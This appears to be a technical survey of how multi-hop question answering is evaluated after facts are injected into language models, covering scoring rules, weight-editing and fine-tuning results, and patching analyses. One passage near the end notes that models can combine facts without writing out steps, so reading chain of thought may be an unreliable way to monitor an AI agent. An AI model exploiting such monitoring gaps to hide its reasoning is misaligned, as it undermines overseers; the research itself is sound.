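When GPT-4o knew the facts needed for a SOCRATES question, it combined them 7.6% of the time when answering directly and 92.8% of the time with chain of thought. But on MQuAKE, chain of thought barely changed GPT-J's baseline, which went from 40.5% to 39.5%. The tester therefore needs a separate baseline for each format.

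### Getting a direct answer

Switching off a model's built-in reasoning mode does not guarantee a direct answer, because many models explain themselves anyway. Testers use several further methods:

- **Worked examples.** Zhong and colleagues put solved questions with short answers above the test question. This works even for models that do not follow instructions well.
- **An instruction.** *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, the paper behind SOCRATES, avoids worked examples because the choice of examples could bias the answers. It presents the question as a sentence with a blank and tells the model to write only the missing words, with no explanation.
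- **A started answer and a short limit.** Shi ends the prompt with "The answer is" and lets the model produce ten tokens.
- **A check of the output.** The tester searches for the bridge and sets aside any answer in which it comes first.

The last check is necessary even with a good prompt. One model in the SOCRATES tests, when asked for the national anthem of the country where a college is based, first wrote that the correct answer was India and then named the Indian anthem, which is a short chain of thought. SOCRATES excludes such cases only if the final answer is correct, so wrong answers that name the bridge first still count as failures and lower the score slightly. A tester who excludes cases should apply the same rule to right and wrong answers, or at least report how many cases the rule excluded.

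Telling a model to think step by step but only "internally" does not seem to help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1% on SOCRATES with this instruction and 8.4% with the ordinary one.

### The measures and their formulas

Let f be the model before the injection and f\* the model after it. For each case i out of N, the tester records four marks, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Hᵢ: f\* answers every single hop of the changed chain correctly.
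- Bᵢ: f answers the original chain correctly.
- Mᵢ: f\* answers the changed chain correctly.
- Pᵢ: the entities that f\* writes out on the way to its answer match the changed chain, in order.

For an edit e, let qₑ be the recall question and oₑ\* the new object. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Edit-wise success | Σₑ 1[f\*(qₑ) = oₑ\*] / number of edits | Share of injected facts the model can recall |
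| Instance-wise accuracy | Σ Hᵢ / N | Share of chains whose hops the model can all recall |
| Multi-hop accuracy | Σ Mᵢ / N | Share of changed chains answered correctly |
| Accuracy given known hops | Σ HᵢMᵢ / Σ Hᵢ | The same share, among chains with no missing fact |
| Own-knowledge baseline | Σ Bᵢ / N | Share of original chains answered correctly before the edit |
| Composition retention | Σ BᵢMᵢ / Σ Bᵢ | Share of chains answered before the edit that are still answered after it |
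| Path accuracy | Σ Pᵢ / N | Share of chains with every written step correct |

The first three measures come from Zhong and colleagues, who also compute instance-wise accuracy before the edit, using f and the original chain. For multi-hop accuracy, they set Mᵢ to 1 if the model answers any of the three wordings correctly.

**Accuracy given known hops** must be calculated from the marks for each case. Dividing multi-hop accuracy by instance-wise accuracy gives the wrong result, because a model sometimes answers a chain correctly after failing one of its hops. A model that knows more facts is also scored on more chains, and the extra chains may be harder, so SOCRATES compares models only on chains whose hops every model knows.

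Shi's results for 213 first-hop edits show that **composition retention** can differ substantially from the overall score. The best method in that paper is Shi's own, a form of fine-tuning called LEGIBLE. The published percentages and win–loss counts for Qwen2.5 7B imply the following numbers.

| | Changed chain right | Changed chain wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain right | 94 | 22 | 116 |
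| Original chain wrong | 57 | 40 | 97 |
| Total | 151 | 62 | 213 |

Retention is 94/116, or 81%. Multi-hop accuracy is 151/213, or 71%, against a baseline of 116/213, or 54%. Retention leaves out the 57 chains that the model could answer only after the edit, and the two overall scores don't show that the model could no longer answer 22 chains it had answered before.

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced **path accuracy** in *PokeMQA*, where they call it hop-wise answering accuracy. They tested MeLLo with Llama 2 7B on the real-world changes in MQuAKE-T, storing one case's edit at a time. MeLLo gave the correct final answer in 97.7% of cases but the correct path in 0.21%.

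One of their examples, from GPT-3.5, suggests how this can happen. The question was who is head of state of the country where the band Buckcherry originated. The model generated a subquestion about the country and correctly drafted "United States of America". The search then returned a stored fact naming Joe Biden as the American head of state. The model gave "Joe Biden" as the answer to the subquestion and stopped there, which happened to be the right final answer. The search could hardly have returned anything else, because the store held only one edit. When the store held all the edits, MeLLo's accuracy with Llama 2 fell to 62.6%.

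Path accuracy is a strict measure. In the Buckcherry case, the model wrote the correct country in a draft that it later replaced, so the recorded path was wrong. The measure also requires written steps in a fixed format, so it can't be used for direct answers. Even a correct written path may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

### Example: combining three wordings

Ju and colleagues report how many of each case's three wordings the edited model answered correctly. For GPT-J after MEMIT edits, the model was right on exactly one wording in 2.17% of cases, on two in 1.97% and on all three in 4.87%. These figures support three different scores:

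- If any correct wording counts: 2.17 + 1.97 + 4.87 = 9.0%.
- On average over the wordings: (1 × 2.17 + 2 × 1.97 + 3 × 4.87) / 3 = 6.9%.
- If all three must be correct: 4.9%.

The choice of rule can change which model looks better. The table adds the scores for Llama 2 7B, calculated from the same paper.

| Rule | GPT-J, MEMIT | Llama 2 7B, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Any wording | 9.0% | 12.6% |
| Average | 6.9% | 7.9% |
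| All wordings | 4.9% | 3.8% |

Llama 2 answers more cases correctly in at least one wording, but GPT-J answers more correctly in all three. The average is the best main score because it estimates how often the model answers a single question correctly. The share of cases with all three correct also helps anyone who needs reliable answers. The any-wording rule is mainly useful for comparison with earlier MQuAKE results, most of which use it.

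Similarly, Shi presents each chain both as a question and as a sentence to complete, and counts a correct answer to either one. LEGIBLE scored 48% on the questions, 63% on the sentences, and 71% when either counted. The baseline also rose, from 40% and 51% to 54%.

### Example: answers that name too much

The usual scoring rule accepts any output that contains the correct answer. "Rishi Sunak, Akshata Murty" would pass, even though it names two people without saying which one is the answer. Shi therefore also reports a strict score, which requires that the answer come in the first clause and that the output not name the bridge or the old answer.

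| Qwen2.5 7B, 213 first-hop edits | Usual score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Own-knowledge baseline | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The ranking stays the same under strict scoring, but the scores change a lot. Comparing LEGIBLE's strict score of 0.50 with the usual baseline of 0.54 would wrongly suggest that the method falls short of the model's own knowledge. Shi writes that strict scoring widens the gap between LEGIBLE and the other methods. On this model, the ratio of LEGIBLE's score to that of plain fine-tuning does rise, from 2.4 to 3.3, but the difference shrinks from 41 to 35 points.

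The strict baseline may also be too low. Shi notes that the unedited model often writes out its reasoning while the trained models answer briefly, so a rule against naming the bridge penalizes the unedited model more. In another experiment, Shi showed Qwen2.5 four examples of direct answers and had a second language model reject any answer that named the bridge first. The unedited model then scored 0.54 on the same original chains. So whether LEGIBLE beats the model's own knowledge depends partly on how well the tester controls the answer format.

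In a test of direct answers, it is fairer to reject a response only if it names the bridge before the answer. For example, "Akshata Murty, the wife of Rishi Sunak" is a direct answer followed by an explanation.

### Matching names and limiting length

Most tests accept any known alias of the correct answer. SOCRATES first converts the text to lower case and removes accents, articles and punctuation, then looks for an alias as a whole word, so that "UK" doesn't match "Ukraine". The alias lists also need checking. Wikidata's aliases for the golfer Jack Nicklaus include "Bear", so a wrong answer that mentions a bear would pass. A correct answer can also be rejected because it uses a name missing from the list. A tester can find many of these errors by reading a sample of the accepted and rejected answers.

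The limit on output length can also change a model's score. Models trained with BRACE repeat its descriptions in their answers, and one output began "that the author of Coraline belongs to that sheep-farming archipelago" before it reached "New Zealand". A ten-token limit can cut off such an answer before the name, and with that limit BRACE scored 0.25 on first-hop edits to Qwen2.5. It scored 0.36 when Shi allowed 64 tokens and scored only the first sentence. Scoring all 64 tokens would have risked accidental matches, because the outputs went on to mention other names. Allowing a longer output and specifying which part to score is safer than setting a very short limit.

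### Chance level

A score of 10% means little if guessing would produce 8%. There are several ways to estimate the chance level, depending on the test:

- **Ask before teaching.** The unedited model's rate of giving the new answer, from step 2 of the run, includes lucky guesses and anything it already knew.
- **Count the options.** When Detkov and colleagues place one chain and 16 decoys in the prompt, a model that picks the end of a chain at random is right about 6% of the time. At six hops, only one of the three models they report in detail, Kimi, clearly did better than chance.
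- **Shuffle the answers.** Balesni and colleagues compared a model's loss (which is high when the model gives the text a low probability) on the correct answers and on answers shuffled between questions. For chains of two invented facts in separate documents, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. This can detect a weak effect that accuracy misses, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

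The accuracy a model can reach by guessing also depends on the scoring rule. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the right answer to each of three wordings of a question, and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

### Small samples

For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 30%, the margin is about 6 percentage points on 213 questions and about 16 on 30 questions. SOCRATES reports a result only if at least 30 chains remain after filtering, which is a low threshold. Filtering can shrink a sample quickly. Detkov and colleagues start with 200 chains of each length, but when a model has to rely on memory, they drop every chain that includes a fact the model has not memorized.

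Questions that share an edit are not independent, so resampling whole edits is a better method. Shi draws edit cases at random, with replacement, 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

When two scores come from the same chains, the tester should compare them chain by chain. On Llama 3 8B, the ranges for LEGIBLE (0.56–0.69) and the baseline (0.44–0.57) overlap slightly. But only LEGIBLE was right on 60 chains, and only the baseline was right on 35. A paired sign test gives p = 0.013, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two methods were equally accurate.

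### What a report must state

- The exact model, when its training data ends, and whether its reasoning mode was on.
- The injection method, the number of facts injected together, and whether the tester restored the weights between cases.
- The dataset version, the number of chains left after each filter, and the number of different edits behind them.
- Separate scores for first-hop and last-hop edits, and for each chain length.
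- How many of the correct answers appear in the injected text.
- The full prompts, including worked examples, with the output limit and sampling settings.
- Accuracy on every single hop, before and after the injection.
- The own-knowledge baseline for the same chains, in the same format and under the same scoring rule.
- The number of wordings per chain and the rule for combining them.
- The matching rule, the source of the aliases, and the treatment of outputs that name the bridge or the old answer.
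- The chance level and how the tester measured it.
- Ranges of uncertainty, calculated over edits, and a paired test for any comparison on the same chains.
- The share of neighbouring and unrelated facts that survived the injection.
- The raw outputs, so that others can apply a different rule.

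## Results for targeted weight edits

When researchers first tested edited models on multi-hop questions, the models recalled most of their new facts but rarely answered the questions correctly. Researchers later grouped the questions by the edited fact's position in the chain of facts needed to answer them. They found that a targeted edit can work about as well as the model's own knowledge when the question names the edited subject, but usually fails when the question doesn't.

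### How the edit takes effect

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all change feed-forward weights in chosen layers so that the model's representation of a subject produces the new object. Researchers call them locate-and-edit methods. Meng and colleagues describe three steps for ROME, which would go as follows for the British edit:

1. Compute the key. ROME gives the model short random texts that end in "United Kingdom" and records the module's internal activations at the last token of the name. Their average is the key k\*.
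2. Find the value. ROME searches for an output v\* that makes the model complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Rishi Sunak". The search also penalizes changes to the way the model completes "United Kingdom is a", so that the model still treats the United Kingdom as a country.
3. Change the weights. ROME replaces W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). The matrix C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text.

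The formula also gives the edit's effect on any other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + α(v\* − Wk\*), where α = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

α is 1 for the subject's own key, so the module outputs v\*, and close to 0 for an unrelated key, so the output hardly changes. A paraphrase that names the United Kingdom produces a key similar to k\*, so the edit still works, while a question about Canada should produce a different key. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, then carries the result to the end of the prompt.

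A multi-hop question names the subject of a first-hop edit, so it can trigger the change. The question "Who leads the government of the country whose capital is London?" relies on a last-hop edit about the United Kingdom but does not name it, so no token in the question produces the matching key. MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate their updates differently but also depend on the subject's key.

### The MQuAKE results

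Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J with the new facts for one MQuAKE-CF case at a time, up to four per case. They counted a chain as correct if the model correctly answered any wording of its multi-hop question.

| Method | Edits recalled | All hops recalled | Chain, direct answer | Chain, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-knowledge baseline | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
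| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Vicuna-7B showed the same pattern. After ROME edits, it recalled 99.7% of the new facts but answered only 6.9% of the chained questions directly, down from 30.2% before editing.

The gap was even wider for the real updates in MQuAKE-T. ROME and MEMIT both achieved perfect recall but answered only 0.3% of the chained questions directly, against a baseline of 34.3%. With chain of thought, ROME reached 11.3%, MEMIT 4.8% and MEND 38.2%, against a baseline of 46.8%. Counting former office-holders as correct raises the baseline, but that can't explain scores close to zero.

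The position of the edits probably explains much of the result. MQuAKE-T's edits concern office-holders, and in the chains that Gao and colleagues reused, the new office-holder is the answer. The edited fact is therefore the last hop, and the question doesn't name its subject. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND did better because it is particularly effective for relations such as head of state. A model that answered any question about a head of state with the new name would also score well, so the result needs a locality test before it counts as evidence of reasoning.

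Accuracy fell further when the researchers injected the edits for many cases together. These scores all use chain of thought:

| Cases edited together | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF: 1 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| MQuAKE-CF: 100 | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| MQuAKE-CF: 1,000 | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| MQuAKE-CF: 3,000 | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| MQuAKE-T: 1 | 4.8% | 38.2% |
| MQuAKE-T: 100 | 1.0% | 17.4% |
| MQuAKE-T: 500 | 0.2% | 12.7% |
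| MQuAKE-T: 1,868 | 0.0% | 4.6% |

The audit's conflicts between edited cases do not explain the decline on MQuAKE-CF, since these scores come from the revised subset, which removed them.

### Were the facts hard-coded?

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods were "hard coding" new facts through local weight changes instead of integrating them with the rest of the model's knowledge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found that unedited GPT-J, when answering directly, already gave the listed new answers in 7.7% of cases in the older version of the 3,000-case subset. The 7% scores for ROME and MEMIT are therefore about what the model would get with no edit, which makes them stronger evidence for Zhong and colleagues' conclusion than they first appear.

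Faulty questions don't explain the failure either. Even if ROME failed all 633 incomplete questions that the audit found in the revised subset, its direct score on the rest would be only 9.4%. Shortcuts learned in pretraining explain some of the wrong answers, but probably in only a few percent of all chains.

The broad conclusion is weaker for short chains and single edits, at least when the model can write out its steps. With chain of thought, ROME answered 37.3% of two-hop questions, close to the baseline of 39.5%, and 23.7% of questions with one edit, against a baseline of 29.1%. Most of the loss came from longer chains with several edits. On questions with four edits, ROME answered 5.0%, against a baseline of 53.9%. About four fifths of the two-hop questions end in an injected object, so the high two-hop score doesn't show that the model could reason onward from a new fact. It does suggest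 that writing out the bridge often helps, because the bridge's name then appears in the text and can trigger the edit. On MQuAKE-T, however, ROME stayed far below the baseline even with chain of thought, so having the name in the text is not always enough.

The strongest evidence against the broad conclusion comes from separating edits by their position in the chain. Zhang and colleagues used about 300 two-hop chains for each position and edited GPT-J with PMET, a refinement of MEMIT.

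| | First-hop edits | Last-hop edits |
|---|---|---|
| Own-knowledge baseline | 50.6% | 41.7% |
| After PMET edits | 64.3% | 2.9% |

PMET scored 64.3% on first-hop edits in GPT-J, where the new object is a wrong answer, so it must have taught the model to do more than repeat new objects. The exact figure is uncertain, since He and colleagues measured only 28.3% for ROME on the same model, with different prompts and chains. But both experiments found a large advantage for first-hop edits.

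Only the dependence on a named subject survives from the hard-coding claim. In a larger set of 786 chains with edits mainly toward the end, PMET edits only slightly reduced how often the model gave the old answer, from 44.3% to 41.9%.

First-hop edits also fail partly because they are too strong. He and colleagues found that after a first-hop ROME edit, GPT-J answered 85 chained questions correctly, and 121 when they removed the injected object from the possible outputs. For the unedited model, removing the first-hop answer raised the count only from 121 to 125. The edited model apparently computed many of the right answers but gave the injected object a higher probability. These counts don't match the paper's main accuracy figures (85 of 240 chains would be 35%, not 28%), so the comparison is only approximate.

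### Why the edited layer matters

Zhang and colleagues also examined in which layers GPT-J retrieves each fact. They translated the internal state at the last token of a two-hop question into word probabilities at every layer. The bridge entity was most prominent in layers 15 to 17, and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the bridge entity in the middle layers made the answer less likely, and the feed-forward modules in layers 17 to 21 appeared to carry this effect.

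Last-hop edits can fail because the model reaches the last hop after it has passed the edited layers. One example changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford and asks for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso was a citizen. PMET wrote its edits into layers 3 to 8, but the model works out that the country is Spain only after those layers, and the later ones still lead to Madrid.

He and colleagues tested the effect of depth by using ROME to write the same facts into different single layers of GPT-J, then asking the model for direct answers.

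| Edited layer | First-hop edit: rephrased recall | First-hop edit: chain | Last-hop edit: rephrased recall | Last-hop edit: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

First-hop edits work best in early layers because later layers can then use the new object. Last-hop edits improve with depth, even though recall gets much worse. At layer 20, their chain accuracy is about 36% of their recall accuracy, compared with 5% at layer 5.

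The fall in recall fits the formula for α. He and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between the subject's keys in the original and rephrased prompts (1 for vectors pointing the same way) dropped from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. A key from a deep layer depends more on the exact wording, so a paraphrase is less likely to trigger the edit. No single layer solves both problems. Copying the edit into six layers raised the score for last-hop edits but severely reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts.

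### Editing for the later hop

Zhang and colleagues designed IFMET to write each fact a second time, in the form needed when the fact is the last hop of a question. IFMET first applies an ordinary PMET edit to layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. It then builds a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", and edits layers 16 to 20 so that the model completes it with "Hartford". The second edit takes its key from the last token of the prompt, so the prompt doesn't have to contain the word "Spain".

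On the older 3,000-case subset, IFMET raised direct accuracy from PMET's 11.2% to 23.0% and chain-of-thought accuracy from 17.0% to 31.0%. The unedited model scored 39.6% and 42.8% on the original chains. Direct accuracy improved more on chains with edits toward the end, from 6.5% to 33.4%, than on chains with edits mainly at the start, from 12.1% to 20.2%.

In a smaller test, the researchers left out parts of the method. PMET scored 15.9% and the full IFMET 28.4%. IFMET scored 15.1% when it used two-hop prompts to edit only shallow layers, and 17.7% when it used single-hop prompts to edit the deeper layers. The improvement therefore needed both the deeper layers and the two-hop prompts, which supports the explanation based on timing.

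However, IFMET's training prompts make its scores harder to interpret. The researchers built these prompts from Wikidata facts that lead to the edited subject, using the same relations as MQuAKE. Some prompts may therefore contain the same chain as a test question. If the edit is to the last hop, such a prompt trains the model to give the exact answer the question requires.

In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) choose what to edit by measuring individual neurons. They distinguish "value" neurons, which directly make the answer more likely, from "query" neurons, which activate value neurons in later layers. When they switched off the 100 most important query neurons in one of two middle layers of GPT-J, performance on two-hop questions fell by 46% or 62%, depending on the layer. ACE ranks layers by the neuron measurements and applies PMET edits to the most important layers for each kind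 of neuron.

| Model | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 35.0% | 38.6% | 37.0% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.8% | 18.7% | 20.8% | 58.2% |

These scores are not comparable with the original MQuAKE results because Yang and colleagues used chain of thought and kept only questions that the unedited models could already answer, which put the baselines above 98%. They also ranked the layers using the dataset's own multi-hop questions, so the method used information about the test.

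ACE's advantage is less consistent than its averages suggest. On GPT-J questions with a single edit, it scored 45.3%, below both PMET (49.3%) and MEMIT (64.3%). Its gains on that model came from questions with several edits. The paper lists GPT-J's query layers as 16 to 18 in its analysis but 3 to 8 in its experimental settings, so it is hard to tell how closely the edits followed the neuron measurements.

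### AlphaEdit by hop position

Shi provides the clearest comparison on newer models. Shi tests direct answers, edits each case separately and reports a separate score for each position. The first four rows use the 213 first-hop edits outside Shi's development set.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-knowledge baseline | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| AlphaEdit, first-hop edits | 53% | 46% | 48% |
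| Plain fine-tuning, first-hop edits | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| AlphaEdit, composition retention | 61% | 60% | 66% |
| AlphaEdit, only the second hop edited | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| AlphaEdit, both hops edited | 10% | 2% | 2% |

After first-hop edits with AlphaEdit, the model answers nearly as many chains as it does from its own knowledge, and many more than after fine-tuning. But many of the individual answers change. On Qwen2.5, the retention figure implies that the model could still answer about 71 of the 116 chains it answered before, and gained about 42 others.

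The collapse in the last two rows occurs because each edit is tied to a named subject. If an edit changes Russia's official language, a question about the official language of Yulia Lipnitskaya's country doesn't trigger it, because the question never names Russia. If the tester instead makes her a citizen of Latvia and also changes Latvia's official language, the first edit can lead the model to Latvia, but the second still isn't triggered because the question doesn't name Latvia.

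The same property makes AlphaEdit precise. It preserved 93% to 99% of neighbouring facts in Shi's tests, whereas plain fine-tuning preserved 26% to 42%.

Shi made the edits separately, so the results don't show how well AlphaEdit would do on the first hop with thousands of edited facts in one model. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit. The model then gave the new object a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of CounterFact facts, compared with 65.7% after MEMIT edits. But this only measures recall, and testers should also measure chains at the same scale because MEMIT's results declined on MQuAKE.

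An editing method that works on one family of models may not work on another. When Suresh and Hariharan applied AlphaEdit to more models, it succeeded on 99.8% of CounterFact edits in Qwen2.5 3B but did much worse on Gemma 2 2B and had no effect on Phi-3 3.8B. They suggest this may be because the models arrange and rescale their feed-forward layers differently.

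## Results for fine-tuned facts and explanations of the missing second hop

Fine-tuning and targeted weight edits have almost opposite weaknesses. A fine-tuned model usually answers a chained question correctly when the injected object is the answer, even if the question does not name the edited subject. It often fails when the injected object is the bridge to another fact, although it can recall that object almost every time. Researchers have found this failure in models of very different sizes, but they disagree about its cause.

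### Chains of two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues found the starkest version of this failure using 693 invented chains, such as one from Russ to his spouse Hay to Hay's birthplace, Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. For the 450 practice chains, the training data contained a question about each fact and the two-hop question, answered both directly and with chain of thought. For the 243 held-out chains, it contained only the questions about each fact. With 30 paraphrases of each example, the data came to 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

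All four models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They also did well on two-hop questions about the 243 held-out chains when they wrote out their steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. The training data included 13,500 direct answers to two-hop questions about the other chains, so the models had seen the format many times. The test was also fairly lenient, because the prompt included 20 worked examples and the two open models could only produce outputs that were answers to some question in the test.

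When the researchers removed the written-out practice examples from Llama's training, it recalled the facts as well as before but did much worse on two-hop questions with chain of thought. Direct answers stayed at chance with every training mixture.

### Two repairs that failed

A model runs through its layers in a fixed order, so it has to identify Hay before the layer where it looks up Hay's birthplace. If fine-tuning stored the birthplace in too early a layer, the model would identify Hay too late to look it up. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because facts scattered at random over the layers would be in the right order about half the time.

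They tested the idea anyway by forcing the order in Llama 3 8B. They trained the model on the first facts using only layers 0–12, then on the second facts using only layers 12–24, and then on the two-hop questions using all layers. They went through these stages twice. The model's loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also weakened recall and chain of thought, so the experiment changed more than the order of the facts.

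The other repair tried to make the model identify the bridge internally. The researchers added a second term to the training loss:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and c is the weight on L_aux. L_aux applies to the model's internal state at layer 10, on the last token of the phrase describing the bridge ("Russ's spouse"). One version favors a state from which the model's output layer would predict "Hay", and the other favors a state similar to the input embedding of "Hay", the vector that represents the name when it enters the network.

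Neither version raised direct accuracy. But the extra loss fell to zero only on the training questions, and on new questions the state at layer 10 was hardly closer to the right bridge than chance. Because the repair didn't produce the right bridge on the test questions, this result doesn't show that a well-formed bridge would be useless.

### One invented fact and one known fact

Models did better when they had learned the second fact in pretraining, as in the questions about fictional people's favourite programming languages. In that test, Llama 3 8B recalled more than 99% of the invented facts but averaged about 20% on the two-hop questions. Its results varied widely between types of entity, so the average does not predict the result for any particular relation.

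In preliminary runs, Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain the contrast with the wholly invented chains.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model has to handle the bridge as both an output and an input. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches it to produce "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay". To answer directly, the model must use the first kind of representation in place of the second. Chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes the name and then processes it as ordinary text. Balesni and colleagues leave open why chains with one real fact sometimes work, even though the model has learned the bridge as an output there too.

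They take the two results together as a warning. Someone who saw models answer questions about real facts might credit them with reasoning when they had only memorized the answers. Someone who saw only the wholly invented chains might conclude that models cannot combine facts without writing out the steps, and that reading those steps is therefore a reliable way to monitor an AI agent. Models contradicted that conclusion when they combined facts in the half-invented chains without writing out the steps.

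### Fine-tuned edits to real facts

Shi measured the same failure with edits to real facts. Fine-tuning scored only 30% on the 213 first-hop edits, more than 20 points below each model's own-knowledge baseline. Missing knowledge is far too rare to explain this, because the fine-tuned models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time and the unedited models knew 86% to 91% of the second hops.

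After plain fine-tuning or CaKE, 25% to 56% of the wrong answers were the injected object itself, such as "Japan" in reply to a question about a head of state. The problem persisted in a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, which answered 38% of the questions correctly after fine-tuning, against a baseline of 61%.

### What patching shows about the bridge

Shi used patching, which replaces one of a model's internal states while it processes a prompt, to find out where the second hop depends on the bridge. For a question about the capital of Stephen Harper's country of citizenship, the procedure works as follows:

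1. Run the unedited model on "This is about Canada" and save its internal state at "Canada" in every layer.
2. Run it on "The capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper is".
3. At the last token of the description of the country, replace the state in one layer with the saved state from the same layer, and let the model finish.

Without a replacement, the three models answered 3% to 6% of such questions correctly. With a replacement in the early to middle layers, they answered 20% to 26% correctly, not far below the 22% to 34% they scored when the prompt named the country. Replacements in late layers hardly helped. All the figures are low because Shi did not check whether the models knew the second hop.

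To find where the dependence ends, Shi then prevented later tokens from attending to the bridge from a given layer onward. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, blocking attention from layer 22 preserved 86% of the correct answers, and blocking it from layer 24 preserved 99%. The second hop therefore seems to draw on the bridge from the early or middle layers until about layer 24.

Shi then looked at the same position in models that had learned a new fact, and compared the state at the bridge with the unedited model's state when it processes the new entity's name. A distance of 0 means the two states are identical.

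| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 24 | Median distance from the new entity | Questions where the bridge is closer to the new entity than to the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.70 | 23% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.79 | 37–38% |
| CaKE | 0.82 | 37–38% |
| LEGIBLE | 0.16 | 100% |

After plain fine-tuning, the model names the new country when asked, but in most questions its internal representation of the phrase "her country of citizenship" still resembles the old one. Shi's summary is that fine-tuning makes the new name a likely output but does not give the phrase the internal state that the second hop uses.

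To test whether this matters, Shi replaced only the bridge's state in the trained models with the unedited model's state for the new entity, using the sentence-completion form of the 213 questions. In Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. It reached 35–45% in Llama 3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy.

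Shi slightly overstates the result in concluding that the second hop is intact and only the bridge is wrong. The same replacement in the unedited models gave 68%, 57% and 58%, so the fine-tuned models had lost something else as well. This may include some of the second-hop facts, since plain fine-tuning also destroyed most of the neighbouring facts that Shi checked. Because the replacement supplies the correct bridge from outside, it shows that much of the second hop still works, but not that the fine-tuned model had a usable copy of the new entity anywhere.

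### The LEGIBLE loss

LEGIBLE turns this diagnosis into a training method. It fine-tunes on the edit sentence and its paraphrases, but adds a term that shapes the bridge. Let s be the subject, o the new object and d(s) a phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of s". Let hₜ(d(s)) be the edited model's state at the end of that phrase in layer t. The target eₜ(o) is the unedited model's state at the last token of o in "This is about o". The new term is the relative squared distance between the two:

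L_read = ‖hₜ(d(s)) − eₜ(o)‖² / ‖eₜ(o)‖²

A matching term, L_keep, penalizes changes to the same phrase for three other subjects of the relation, so that one person's new citizenship does not alter everyone else's. The full loss is

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep), with w = 3.

The second hop stops using the bridge at layer t, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5 7B, 18 in Llama 3 8B and 26 in Qwen3 8B. Shi chose t using chains outside the test. The model itself generates the descriptions from a template for each relation, and training includes no multi-hop questions.

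As a control, Shi changed only the target. Accuracy was 22% to 23% when the target was the vector that makes the model output the new name, and 25% to 27% when it was the name's input embedding. Both accuracies are below that of plain fine-tuning, and both targets resemble ones that Balesni and colleagues had tried. Accuracy was 49% to 67% when the target was a state from a prompt in which the model was about to copy the name. Shi's explanation is that this state also contains the model's representation of the entity, so making a name easy to output does no harm if that representation is present.

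### How well LEGIBLE works

LEGIBLE correctly answered 71% of the first-hop-edit questions on Qwen2.5, 62% on Llama 3 and 63% on Qwen3. Without the 31 questions whose answers appear in the training text, the scores were 66%, 57% and 57%, above the own-knowledge baselines of 53%, 50% and 50%. On Qwen2.5 14B, it scored 78% against a baseline of 61%.

The method also worked on the half-invented chains from Balesni and colleagues. Shi's version has 18 sets of facts and 1,380 two-hop questions, and each model learned all 20 facts in a set together.

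| Half-invented chains, direct answers | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Better of the two earlier bridge losses | 22% | 20% |
| LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |
| Second hop with the real entity named | 67% | 66% |

The last row shows the practical ceiling. On Llama 3, LEGIBLE closed about 70% of the gap between the score before training and that ceiling, while plain fine-tuning closed about 15%.

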